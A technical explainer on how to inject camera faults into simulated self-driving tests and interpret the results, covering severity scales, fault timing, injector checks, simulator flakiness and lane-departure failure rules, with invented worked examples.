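The assessors match the faults only at the top of the range, so the severity at level 3 depends on how the programmer wrote the formula. Suppose the scene becomes unreadable just above a noise standard deviation of 100 grey levels, and the assessors set level 5 at 100. If the five steps divide the standard deviation equally, level 3 is 60. If they divide the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equally, level 3 has a variance of 6,000, which is a standard deviation of about 77. The mismatch can be larger between different faults, because one may do most of its visible damage in the first step and another in the last.

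For its rain, snow and smoke overlays, the same library instead sets severity levels at equal steps of opacity between 0.2 and 1, without using assessors. The severity of a freeze or a delay cannot be based on legibility either, because each image remains fully readable.

Hu and colleagues replaced the assessors with an experiment. They measured the damage to an image as 1 minus its "visual information fidelity", an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. A score of 0 means no visible damage, and 1 means that no visual information survives. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 0.2 seconds each and chose whether they showed a car. For each of eight effects, the researchers altered 1,000 images, showed each to five people, and found the level of damage at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. They then required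 a network to be at least as accurate on images altered up to that threshold as on unaltered ones.

The thresholds ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for defocus blur. Although the scale was designed to measure visible damage, a value of 0.6 was too much for people to tolerate when colours changed randomly, yet easily tolerable for noise or blur. None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but on the larger photographs their accuracy fell short by less than one percentage point.

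A driving test can use this method, but it can't reuse the numbers. The threshold for frost was 0.84 on the larger photographs and 0.61 on a set of very small ones. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, since a smaller drop in accuracy would be statistically significant with more participants. Recognising a car at a glance is also a different task from judging the distance to a lane line.

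Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, which tested 7,718 people on 14 effects and 16 kinds of object. Human accuracy fell slowly as damage increased, then much faster beyond a turning point. They also examined ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that alters photographs at five preset strengths. Depending on the effect, its images covered only 33 to 59 per cent of the range of visible damage, and its Gaussian noise images included almost none of the milder half. One network scored higher than a closely related network on ImageNet-C but lower over the whole range.

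Matching faults by human difficulty would not make them equally hard for a network. Shen and colleagues found that Gaussian noise and uniform noise (random values spread evenly over a range) affected people alike, but above 0.8 on their damage measure, the networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. The measure also excludes geometric changes, so it cannot grade the severity of a camera moving on its mount. A report should therefore add the physical value behind each level, because readers cannot compare faults from level numbers alone.

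### Severity sweeps

In a severity sweep, the tester drives the same routes at several strengths and plots the failure rate against severity. Averaging over the levels discards most of this information, as Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge of their own results. In the Udacity simulator, frosted glass and a change of image scale both left an average success rate of 70 per cent, but the reported spread between levels was three times as large for frosted glass. (They label the spread a standard deviation, but some of its values exceed 200, which is impossible for percentages.)

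The invented results below show how different faults can share an average. Each cell gives the number of failures on the ten roads.

| Invented fault | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of focus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 40% |
| Dirt over the lane line | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Low light | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 40% |

The car tolerates some loss of focus before it fails badly. Dirt causes problems even at its mildest, perhaps because it hides the same piece of line at every opacity tested. Low light becomes harmless again at level 5 because we assume that a monitor detects the nearly black image and stops the car safely, and that the pass rule accepts a safe stop.

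A full sweep of one fault takes 50 drives here. PerturbationDrive can shorten it by starting at a low intensity and raising it until the car fails, then moving on to the next fault. A tester who expects most strong faults to cause failure can instead start at the highest intensity and lower it until the car passes. Both searches assume that harm grows with severity, which isn't true of low light in these tests. The ascending search stops at level 2 and counts every higher level as unsafe, even though the car passes all ten roads at level 5. The descending search stops at level 5 and misses the nine failures at level 3.

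In the Autoware campaign, for example, total loss of the gyroscope did less harm than severe noise. Before using either shortcut, the tester should run at least one full sweep of each fault. Fitting a smooth curve to the results can also hide such cases. Shen and colleagues fit curves that can only fall as damage rises, which is reasonable for people looking at photographs but would flatten the low-light result.

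Stopping at the first failure also means that the "level at which the car fails" drops as the tester runs more drives at each level, even though the policy has not changed. If the true failure rate at level 1 is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent in ten independent drives and 92 per cent in 50. The tester can avoid this by running the same number of drives at every level and reporting the failure rate for each.

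### How long the fault lasts and whether it repeats

A transient fault occurs once and clears, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one stays until someone repairs or restarts the part. Possenti and colleagues link these patterns to causes. Lost data packets and dropped frames are transient or intermittent, whereas a crashed sensor driver delivers no data until it is restarted. A shock can misalign a sensor suddenly, while ageing or vibration does so gradually. Their toolkit injects faults in bursts of consecutive faulty frames, on a schedule the tester can repeat.

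A description of an intermittent fault should give the length of each run of faulty frames as well as the share of frames that are faulty. If the invented car's image freezes for 20 frames in a row, the policy drives on an old picture for a second. If the same number of frozen frames alternate with good ones, the policy gets a new picture every tenth of a second. Durations should also be in seconds, since 30 frames last 1.5 seconds at this car's 20 frames per second but only one second at 30 frames per second.

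The effect of noise also depends on whether it changes from frame to frame. Suppose noise typically makes the policy misjudge the car's position in the lane by 10 cm. If the injector draws fresh noise for every frame and the errors are independent, their average over one second, or 20 frames, is typically only about 2 cm. The car's motion averages out some of the error in this way because the car cannot follow every small steering correction. If the injector repeats one noise pattern, the error may point the same way in every frame and stay near 10 cm. A tester who redraws a pattern that would be fixed in a real camera may therefore make the fault much milder.

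Many real faults lie between these cases. A raindrop, for example, slides across the lens over many frames. Leonhard and colleagues simulate this by giving each drop a position, size and velocity and updating them every frame, so the drops move smoothly instead of flickering.

### Where the fault starts

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that a driving system's ability to compensate depended on the number of faults and when they were injected. In one run, a fault in the throttle value lasted 30 consecutive frames and began when the vehicle no longer had enough time to stop. This fault was in a command rather than a sensor, but a camera fault just before a bend leaves equally little time.

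Comparing start times fairly requires holding the duration constant. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, a study of openpilot, compared faults started at chosen moments with faults started at random moments, but their durations also differed. The chosen faults lasted only while the driving situation that triggered them continued, whereas the random faults lasted until the end of the simulation. Any difference in the number of hazards could therefore come from the start time, the duration or both.

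It is usually better to start a fault at a fixed point on the road than at a fixed time. Ten seconds into a drive, a policy that travels at 8 m/s has covered 80 m and one that travels at 6 m/s has covered 60 m, so the first may be in a bend while the second is still on the straight.

### A frozen image at the start of a bend

Let the invented car travel at 8 m/s along the centre of its lane towards a bend of 25 m radius. The image freezes exactly as the car enters the bend. The last picture shows a car well placed on a straight road, so the policy, which we assume uses only the current image, keeps the wheel straight. After t seconds the car has travelled x = 8t metres in a straight line, and its distance from the lane centre is:

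cross-track error = √(25² + x²) − 25

If the car points along the lane, its side crosses the lane edge at 1.1 m. The last column gives the widest turn that would keep the car within that margin if the policy reacted as soon as the image returned.

| Length of freeze | Cross-track error | Angle away from the lane | Turn needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.08 m | 5° | 24 m radius |
| 0.5 s | 0.32 m | 9° | 18 m radius |
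| 0.75 s | 0.71 m | 13° | 9 m radius |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 18° | too late |

The error grows roughly with the square of the time, so doubling the freeze from half a second to one second nearly quadruples it. The car reaches the 1.1 m margin after about 0.94 seconds, or 19 frames. A freeze of 0.75 seconds ends before that, but the car must then turn with a radius of 9 m to stay within the margin. At 8 m/s, that turn needs about 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

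These figures are slightly generous because the car is pointing outwards. If it is 4.5 m long, its front corner crosses the line after about 0.67 seconds, so the car would fail the 0.75-second freeze under a pass rule that checks every corner.

The result depends on when the freeze begins. If it begins in the middle of the bend, the last image shows a bend, and the policy may hold the correct steering angle until the road straightens. If it begins just before the end of the bend, the car keeps turning after the road straightens and leaves the road on the inside.

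Random start times would make failures from the same fault look rare. For example, a two-second freeze might be tested on a 25-second drive with one bend, counting only freezes during which the car enters the bend. To leave at least 0.94 seconds of frozen driving in the bend, the freeze must begin no more than 1.06 seconds before the entry, as about 4 per cent of random start times would. A tester who always starts the freeze at the entry would record a failure every time. If real freezes start at random moments, 4 per cent is the better estimate of how often they cause a failure, but starting the freeze at the entry is the better way to find the weakness. Jha and colleagues' measure of time to violation also depends on when the fault starts. If a longer freeze begins 50 m before the bend, the car first drives harmlessly for 6.25 seconds, which lengthens the measured time without making the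 policy safer.

Testing every combination of five severities, three starting places and four durations takes 60 settings for one fault, or 600 drives and about four hours of simulated driving over the ten roads. The tester can rule out many of these settings by considering what causes each fault. A lens that has lost focus stays out of focus, so that fault needs a range of severities but only one duration, the whole drive. A freeze has no severity apart from its duration, so the tester can use the drives to try durations between a quarter of a second and two seconds, starting at the entry, middle and end of each bend.

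## Injecting the faults and checking the test bench

A piece of software called the injector adds the faults chosen for the invented car to the camera stream between the simulator and the policy. A bug in the injector can delay the images, swap their colours or leave them unchanged, and the final failure count wouldn't reveal it. The count can be unreliable even if the injector is correct, because in many simulators the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with identical settings.

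### The injection loop

In the invented car, the loop runs 20 times per simulated second:

1. The simulator renders a camera frame and marks it with a frame number and the simulated time.
2. The injector intercepts the frame before it reaches the policy and keeps an untouched copy.
3. If the fault is active at this point on the road, the injector alters the frame.
4. The injector gives the altered frame its original number and time stamp and passes it to the policy.
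5. The policy returns a command, and the simulator moves the car by one time step.
6. The log stores both versions of the frame, the fault setting, the random seeds, the command and the car's true position.

Other software may use an image's time stamp to match it with a speed or LiDAR reading. If the injector writes the current time on each altered frame, the match may be wrong, which adds an unintended timing fault to the test. For a delay fault, the right time stamp depends on the cause. If a buffer holds an image after the camera has stamped it, the image keeps its original time stamp, so a monitor can notice the delay. If the computer stamps images on arrival, the late image appears current.

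Storing both the clean and the faulty version of each frame lets the tester diagnose a failure afterward. Suppose the policy steered 1 degree to the left on a blurred frame. The tester gives it the stored clean frame from the same instant, and it steers 4 degrees to the right. The car's position is the same in both images, so the 5-degree difference comes from the blur and not from earlier drift. A policy that remembers past images needs the whole clean sequence for this comparison.

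### Three places to intercept the data

| Interception point | What the injector alters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor | light readings, before image processing | needs a model of the image processor |
| Finished image | the picture that the policy receives | misses the processor's reaction to the fault |
| Perception output | a list of objects and their positions | does not show which sensor fault would cause the error |

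Injecting a fault into the raw sensor readings can give a very different picture from injecting it into the finished image. Suppose dirt lets only half the light through the lens. If the injector halves the raw readings, an image processor with automatic gain doubles them to compensate, and the policy receives a picture of normal brightness with more visible noise. If the injector halves the finished image, the policy receives a dark picture. Only the noisy picture resembles what a camera with automatic gain would deliver. But most simulators produce finished colour images, so a tester who wants to work on raw readings has to add the image processor.

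Intercepting the finished image is usually enough to inject frozen, delayed and missing frames, because these faults don't change the picture itself. The invented car's test bench uses this method for all its faults and adds matching noise for low light.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) chose the third point. They use "hallucination" for a false perception that the rest of the car treats as real. In their example, an insect lands on a rear camera, and the software that assembles an all-round view shows a giant fly blocking the road. Their tool alters the information that perception passes to planning and control without changing the sensors, so the test doesn't depend on the type of sensor or the network that interprets its data.

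The experiment consisted of 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, including 8,695 baseline runs. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, angular drift and late information each significantly raised the odds of a collision. A sixth fault, linear drift, reduced the smallest distance between vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, so counting only collisions would have shown no clear effect.

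A designer can use these results to see which perception errors the planner handles badly. To predict the effect of a smeared lens, the designer would also need to know how often the smear makes the perception software miss an object, a step Nascimento and colleagues deliberately leave out. The method also requires perception and planning to be separate. The invented policy turns an image directly into a command, so it has no list of objects to alter.

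### PerturbationDrive and its time budget

PerturbationDrive alters finished images. Leonhard and colleagues divide it into three components. The Perturbation Controller is a library of effects that share one programming interface, so a tester can add a new effect without changing the rest. The Simulator Adapter takes each frame from Udacity, DonkeyCar or CARLA, applies the effect and forwards the result to the policy. The Benchmarking Controller runs the drives, detects collisions and lane departures, and logs the frames, commands and vehicle states so that the tester can replay a failure. It can also search for harmful combinations of road and fault.

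The adapter limits each frame to 33.3 milliseconds to keep the simulation running at 30 frames per second. Some effects are hard to run within that limit. One group alters only the parts of the image that influence the network most, and finding those parts takes an extra calculation. To save time, the tool can reuse the result for several frames, but the altered patch may then lag behind the object it should cover.

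Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded zoom blur from their 2025 benchmark because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame. The invented car's frames arrive every 50 milliseconds, so an injector this slow can't keep up if, as we assume, the simulated world keeps moving while it works. If the injector skips the frames it has no time for, the policy receives about ten images per second instead of 20, and the car travels 0.76 m while the injector processes each one. If the injector queues the frames instead, the delay keeps growing. After ten seconds, the policy is steering by an image almost five seconds old, taken 38 m back. The car then leaves the road at the next bend, and the tester records a failure under zoom blur, though clean images with the same delay would have had much the same result.

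Most simulators offer a synchronous mode to avoid this, which stops the simulated clock until the policy has produced its output. A slow injector then lengthens the test without making the images late. At 95.6 milliseconds per frame, zoom blur would add about 48 seconds of computing time to each 500-frame drive. A bench with real vehicle hardware usually can't stop the clock, so its injector has to be fast enough to deliver the images on time.

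If the clock must keep running while the injector processes a frame, a control run can separate the effect of the blur from the effect of the delay. The injector computes the blurred frame, discards it, and forwards the clean frame when the blurred one would have been ready. Any failures beyond those in ordinary clean runs then come from the delay. The tester should also log the processing time of every frame, because a few frames can take 200 milliseconds even when the average is 20.

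### Checks before any result counts

The first check is to drive every route without a fault. Leonhard and colleagues did this for the ten roads they used to rank their effects and confirmed that the policy could finish all ten. Each road had eight 25-metre segments with turns of up to 35 degrees. If the policy fails a road when the camera has no fault, the tester can repair the route, replace it before the campaign starts, or keep it and report its fault-free failure rate. The fault-free runs should use the same computer and software versions as the faulty ones.

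Next, the tester switches on a pass-through injector, which handles every frame but changes nothing. The frames should match the originals pixel for pixel and arrive on time. A common mistake is to confuse the order of the colour channels, because some image libraries store red first and others blue. False colours alone made DAVE-2 fail most of its drives in Udacity, so a bench with this mistake could produce a high failure rate for any fault, even a mild one. Compression and resizing inside the injector are harder to see, but an exact comparison finds them too.

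The opposite check uses a fault so strong that the car must fail. For the invented car, the tester can reuse the drives that had no camera image on the three roads with bends, with any automatic stop switched off. If the car still gets round the bends and no other component is steering, the altered images are not reaching the policy. If the car leaves the road and the log contains no failure, the failure detector is broken.

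Failure detectors are sometimes faulty. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a scenario in which a software bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier. This happened in all ten repeats, yet CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. The tester should therefore deliberately trigger each kind of failure at least once, for instance by steering the car into a wall, and check that the log shows the correct count.

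The tester should also check how the test bench generates random numbers. Suppose the tester adds other cars to the invented roads, and one random-number generator controls both their behaviour and the camera noise. The noise uses hundreds of thousands of random numbers per frame, so switching it on changes every later number used for the traffic. The clean and noisy runs then contain different traffic, and a collision in the noisy run may have nothing to do with the noise. With separate generators, the tester can keep the traffic the same while switching the noise on or off, or changing it. The tester should seed the noise generator once per drive, because using the same seed at every frame would repeat the same noise pattern.

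Finally, the tester has to look at saved frames. The most useful are the last frame before the fault, the first and last frames during it, and the first frame after it. They show whether the programmer applied noise to the wrong scale of pixel values, or whether the fault began after the bend instead of before it. A freeze can't be seen in a single frame, so the tester has to compare several in a row.

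### Why identical settings give different verdicts

Even after all these checks, two runs with the same road, fault and seeds may end differently. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains why. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was designed for games. A game has to respond quickly and look smooth, but the same inputs don't have to produce exactly the same result each time.

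One cause is a variable time step. Many games advance the physics by however long the previous frame took to draw, so a busy computer takes longer steps and calculates a slightly different path. Another cause is parallel processing, because the engine divides its work among many processor cores, which can finish in a different order from run to run.

That order affects the arithmetic because computers round their results. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues list rounding among the likely causes of changing verdicts. Chance and colleagues object that the same operations in the same order always produce the same rounding error, so they attribute the differences between runs to the changing order. This seems right, and it means higher precision would shrink the differences without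 removing them.

In a closed loop, even a tiny difference can grow from one frame to the next. Chance and colleagues measured how much variation the simulator itself produces, without a driving policy. They ran six tests in CARLA, with 1,000 repeats each, in which cars and pedestrians followed fixed paths at a T-junction while other programs put varying loads on the computer. When two pedestrians walked without any cars, their paths were practically identical every time. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a car's position reached 59 cm, more than half of the invented car's 1.1 m margin. A second car not involved in the collision also began to deviate about five seconds later.

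Before the first collision, and with the computer's load at or below 75 per cent, the deviation stayed under 1 cm in all six tests. Giving the simulator priority over other programs helped somewhat, but tying it to one processor core improved the result by only 2 per cent. These limits apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, so other testers need to find their own. Running several simulations side by side to save time raises the load and may make the results less repeatable.

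Rare deviations are easy to miss with too few repeats. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 repeats would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no deviation that large.

### How often the verdict changes

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how flaky simulators affect test results. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times, using synchronous mode and fixing the random seeds they could control. They called a test "hard flaky" if it passed in some runs and failed in others. Most of their results in the table are ranges because they checked up to four requirements, including staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles.

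In their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a learned policy that drives from a camera, a LiDAR and a speedometer. They used a different driving network for MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin later expanded the work in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a newer CARLA version and the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive.

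| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| | CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| | CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot, with traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| | BeamNG, same autopilot, empty one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31.3% |
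| | MetaDrive, small network | 200 | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, later study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| | MetaDrive, small network | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The two groups count differently. Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any kind changes between repeats. A car that hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second has failed both times, but the scenario still counts as flaky. Their percentages therefore probably overstate how often a pass-or-fail verdict changes. The rise from 31.3 to 43.6 per cent does not show that CARLA became less repeatable, because the scenarios also changed, and each Bench2Drive route contains a critical event such as another car cutting in.

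The later study also compared the complete record of sensor data and commands from two runs. In CARLA, the similarity score fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds. The score multiplies the similarities of all the entries so far, about 480 by then, so it can be low even when the runs are very similar. If each pair of entries were 99.5 per cent alike, the score would be 9 per cent.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs first differed within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario rather than anything the policy does. If CARLA's developers fixed the set-up, many of the differences might disappear. In the 2025 study, MetaDrive had a similar problem when scenarios ran one after another, and Osikowicz and colleagues fixed it by explicitly resetting the environment before each one.

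The 1 per cent flakiness rate for lane keeping on an empty road is encouraging for the invented car. The same simulator and autopilot gave flaky results in up to 74 per cent of tests with traffic and a junction. In the later CARLA study, the unstable counts were mainly collisions with vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic, while lane departures hardly varied. But the 1 per cent comes from a built-in autopilot. The lane-keeping verdict changed in 40 of 100 tests of Transfuser, whose design is closer to the invented policy, compared with 12 of 1,000 for Pylot in the same simulator. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single network reacts to small differences between images, which Pylot's conventional controller may correct. The flakiness of a lane-keeping bench with a learned policy could fall anywhere between these figures, so the tester has to measure it.

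### Reducing flakiness and measuring what remains

The tester can remove some of the variation by using a fixed time step, synchronous mode, fixed seeds and software versions, and a lightly loaded computer, and by restarting the simulator before each drive. Ending each drive at the first collision also helps, because what happens after a collision is the least repeatable part. Amini and colleagues had taken several of these steps when they measured their 74 per cent, so the settings alone don't guarantee repeatable results.

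Both studies by Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial before the main campaign, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. The invented car has only ten roads to drive, but driving each with a healthy camera, with dirt on the lens and with a one-second freeze gives 30 scenarios. At ten runs each, the 300 drives take about two hours of simulated time. A scenario that produces many different outcomes needs more repeats.

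Deleting the flaky tests would be a mistake, because some of them may show real weaknesses in the driving system. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. The others showed unstable control or ordinary differences between drives.

Counting a test as failed if any of its repeats fails is equally misleading. Amini and colleagues found 240 lane-keeping failures when they ran each BeamNG test once, and 669 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Keeping the worst result is a sensible way to look for failures, but it inflates the failure rate because every repeat is another chance to fail. The record should instead give the number of failures out of the number of runs, for both clean and faulty drives.

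The clean repeats matter because flakiness can look like the effect of a fault. Suppose the invented car fails on a particular road in 20 per cent of runs, whether or not there is dirt on the lens. With one clean run and one dirty run, there is a 16 per cent chance that the clean run passes and the dirty run fails, and the tester would wrongly blame the dirt. More repeats lower this risk but increase the number of trials.

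Flaky failures are also hard to debug because the developer may replay the drive and see nothing wrong. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) shorten a failing test step by step, using repeated runs and a statistical comparison after each cut to check that the same failure still occurs. On an elevator system and a small robot controlled by a neural network, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because less happened before the failure to make the runs differ. If a freeze in the last bend of a 200 m road makes the invented car fail in only some repeats, the developer could start the car 20 m before that bend and try again. The shortened drive is useful for finding the cause, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often the car would fail on the full route.

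## Deciding what counts as failure

The tester's definition of failure also affects how often the verdict changes between repeats of a test. "The car left its lane" could mean that one tyre touched the line for a tenth of a second or that half the car spent ten seconds in the oncoming lane. The definition also has to cover cars that stop, crash partway through a run, or reach the end after driving badly.

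### When a car has left its lane

A boundary-exit rule has to specify which part of the car must cross the lane edge, how far, for how long and on which side. In this invented example, the lane is 4 m wide and the car is 1.8 m wide. If the car points along the lane, its side reaches the lane edge at a cross-track error of 1.1 m, its centre reaches the edge at 2.0 m, and the whole car is outside at 2.9 m. Suppose the tester makes 100 runs with dirt on the lens and records the largest cross-track error in each.

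| Largest error in the run | Invented runs | Rule: side crosses (1.1 m) | Rule: centre crosses (2.0 m) | Rule: whole car outside (2.9 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.1 m | 70 | pass | pass | pass |
| 1.1 to 2.0 m | 18 | fail | pass | pass |
| 2.0 to 2.9 m | 5 | fail | fail | pass |
| Above 2.9 m | 7 | fail | fail | fail |
| **Failures** | **out of 100** | **30** | **12** | **7** |

The same 100 runs give a failure rate of 30, 12 or 7 per cent, depending on whether failure means that the car touches the line, that its centre crosses or that the whole car crosses. The rule can also change which of two policies looks better. Suppose a second policy drifts less often but is less likely to recover when it does, so that it fails 20, 15 and 12 times in 100 runs under the same three rules. It does better than the first policy if touching the line counts as failure, but worse under the other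 two rules. A tester can report all three counts from the same runs, provided the simulator doesn't end a run as soon as the car touches the line.

These distances are too generous for a car that points outwards, because its front corner crosses first, as in the frozen-image example. For the same 4.5 m car at an angle θ to the lane, this happens at a cross-track error of:

2.0 − 2.25 sin θ − 0.9 cos θ

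If the car is angled 10 degrees to the lane, a corner crosses the line when the car's centre is 0.72 m from the middle of the lane, instead of 1.1 m when the car is parallel to it. A program that checks only the centre's position will miss such crossings, so it should use the car's heading to calculate the positions of all four corners.

Counting a departure only if it lasts for some time excludes brief touches, but it can give odd results. Suppose a run fails if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for two seconds, or 16 m of road. A car that drives 0.6 m off centre for three seconds then fails without touching the line, while one that swings 1.5 m off centre and quickly returns passes, even though its side was 40 cm over the line. This rule suits measuring sloppy lane keeping but not the danger of hitting another car, because a collision takes only an instant. A tester who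 wants to ignore brief touches can count small crossings only if they last at least half a second, and still fail any run in which the car's centre crosses the line.

The side on which a car leaves its lane matters. Where traffic keeps right, a car that leaves to the left faces oncoming traffic, while one that leaves to the right ends up on the verge. If the log stores cross-track error without a plus or minus sign, nobody can tell the two cases apart afterwards.

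The original scoring formula in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, gave driving direction no weight. NAVSIM simulates a car following the path a policy plans for the next four seconds, then scores the result. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths with nearly the same progress and the same results on the other scored checks. One path in each pair followed the correct lane, and the other ran against traffic for 8.8 m on average. Because the formula ignored direction, the mean scores differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A later version of the score includes driving direction.

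Zhu and colleagues also found that planned paths failed the benchmark's comfort check in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations, so the check barely distinguished between policies. A boundary rule can be just as lax, so it is worth storing each run's largest cross-track error as well as whether the run passed.

### Tolerances in lane-keeping competitions

Software-testing researchers hold competitions in which programs design roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. The organisers set an "out-of-bound tolerance", the share of the car that may be outside the lane before the run counts as a failure. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) used 0.85 for BeamNG.AI, the driver supplied with the BeamNG simulator, and 0.1 for DAVE-2, the camera-driven network that Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024)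 kept both values. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a related competition that began in 2025, in which entrants had to choose which existing tests to run. Its tolerance was 0.5, according to *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025).

For a car that points along the invented lane, the cross-track error at the limit is 1.1 m plus the tolerance times 1.8 m.

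| Competition and driver | Speed limit | Tolerance | Same limit for the invented car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024, DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.1 | 1.28 m |
| 2025, BeamNG.AI | 120 km/h | 0.5 | 2.00 m |
| 2023 and 2024, BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 2.63 m |

Biagiola and colleagues explain that DAVE-2 drives more slowly, so they lowered its tolerance to trigger failures. This makes sense in a contest between failure-finding tools, since no tool can win if the car never fails. But it would be a bad way to set the limit when measuring a failure rate, because the organisers chose the limit partly for the number of failures it produces.

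The failure counts for BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2 cannot show which was better at keeping its lane. The winning tool of 2023 found an average of 43 failures per session for BeamNG.AI and six for DAVE-2, even though BeamNG.AI had a far more lenient failure limit. BeamNG.AI also drove at up to nearly three times DAVE-2's speed, and it knew the shape of the whole road in advance, while DAVE-2 could use only its camera.

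Papers can give different limits even for a well-documented competition. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) gives the 2023 requirement as at most 95 per cent of the car outside the lane, not 85. On the invented road, this would move the limit from 2.63 m to 2.81 m. A report should state the rule it used in full, since a reference to the competition may not be enough to reproduce it.

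The definition of failure also affects how repeatable the tests are. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) describe SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts from a road's shape whether a simulated car will fail on it, so that testers can skip roads the car will probably pass. While collecting data for the tool, they found that between 1 and 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failing test. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another even though nothing in the test has changed.

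A likely reason is that a verdict changes most easily when the car comes close to the limit. Suppose the largest cross-track error on each of 100 invented roads varies by up to 5 cm between repeats. If it is usually within 5 cm of 1.1 m on five roads and within 5 cm of 2.9 m on only one, five verdicts can change under the rule that the car's side must not cross, but only one can change under the whole-car rule. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues discarded their flaky tests, which probably removed many borderline drives and made the remaining ones easier to predict.

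### The 2,700-run camera campaign

A tester who records only whether the car arrives, as AVFI does with its mission success rate, needs no boundary rule. Ceccarelli and Secci used nearly the same measure in the driving part of their camera study, which shows what it can miss.

The tests used CARLA and a trained policy that received one front-camera image and the car's speed. At each step, the policy marked five points on the image for the car to follow, and a simple controller turned these into steering, throttle and braking. The policy's training had included images with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours, so some of the injected faults partly resembled its training images.

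The tasks were to drive straight, make one turn, and follow a longer route with several turns. The researchers prepared 50 runs of each, in three kinds of weather and with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians in the town. They drove all 150 runs with clean images and then repeated them under each of 17 camera faults, keeping the starting positions of vehicles and pedestrians the same. The 18 conditions gave 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. Each fault affected every image in a run.

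A run succeeded if the car reached its destination within a time limit calculated from an average speed of 10 km/h. It failed if time ran out or the car hit something. The original benchmark let cars continue after a collision, but Ceccarelli and Secci ended the run at that point because they prioritized safety over distance travelled.

With clean images, the policy had four collisions in 150 runs, all on the longer routes. It had only slightly more with a single dead pixel (five) and with banding (six). The worst results came from a black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Most collisions happened in turns, while the policy could generally still avoid a vehicle in front. The researchers suggest that the policy could still detect large objects ahead in the damaged images but could no longer work out a proper path.

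Some runs succeeded even under the worst faults. On some straight roads, the car finished with a black image because nothing was in its way, and these runs counted the same as runs in which the policy could see the road. The rule also set no limit on lane position, so a car could cross into the oncoming lane and still succeed if it hit nothing.

The faults ranked differently by success rate than by number of collisions, mostly because of timeouts. In a few cases, the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again. A run like this lowers the success rate as much as hitting the vehicle would, but it doesn't add to the collision count.

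### Why completion penalises a safe stop

Measuring failure by completion rate can favour the more dangerous policy, because a policy that recognises it has lost its only camera and stops safely never reaches the end of the road. Suppose two policies receive no image on any of the ten roads. One stops safely every time, so its completion rate is 0 per cent. The other drives straight on, finishing the seven straight roads and leaving its lane on the three with bends, so its completion rate is 70 per cent.

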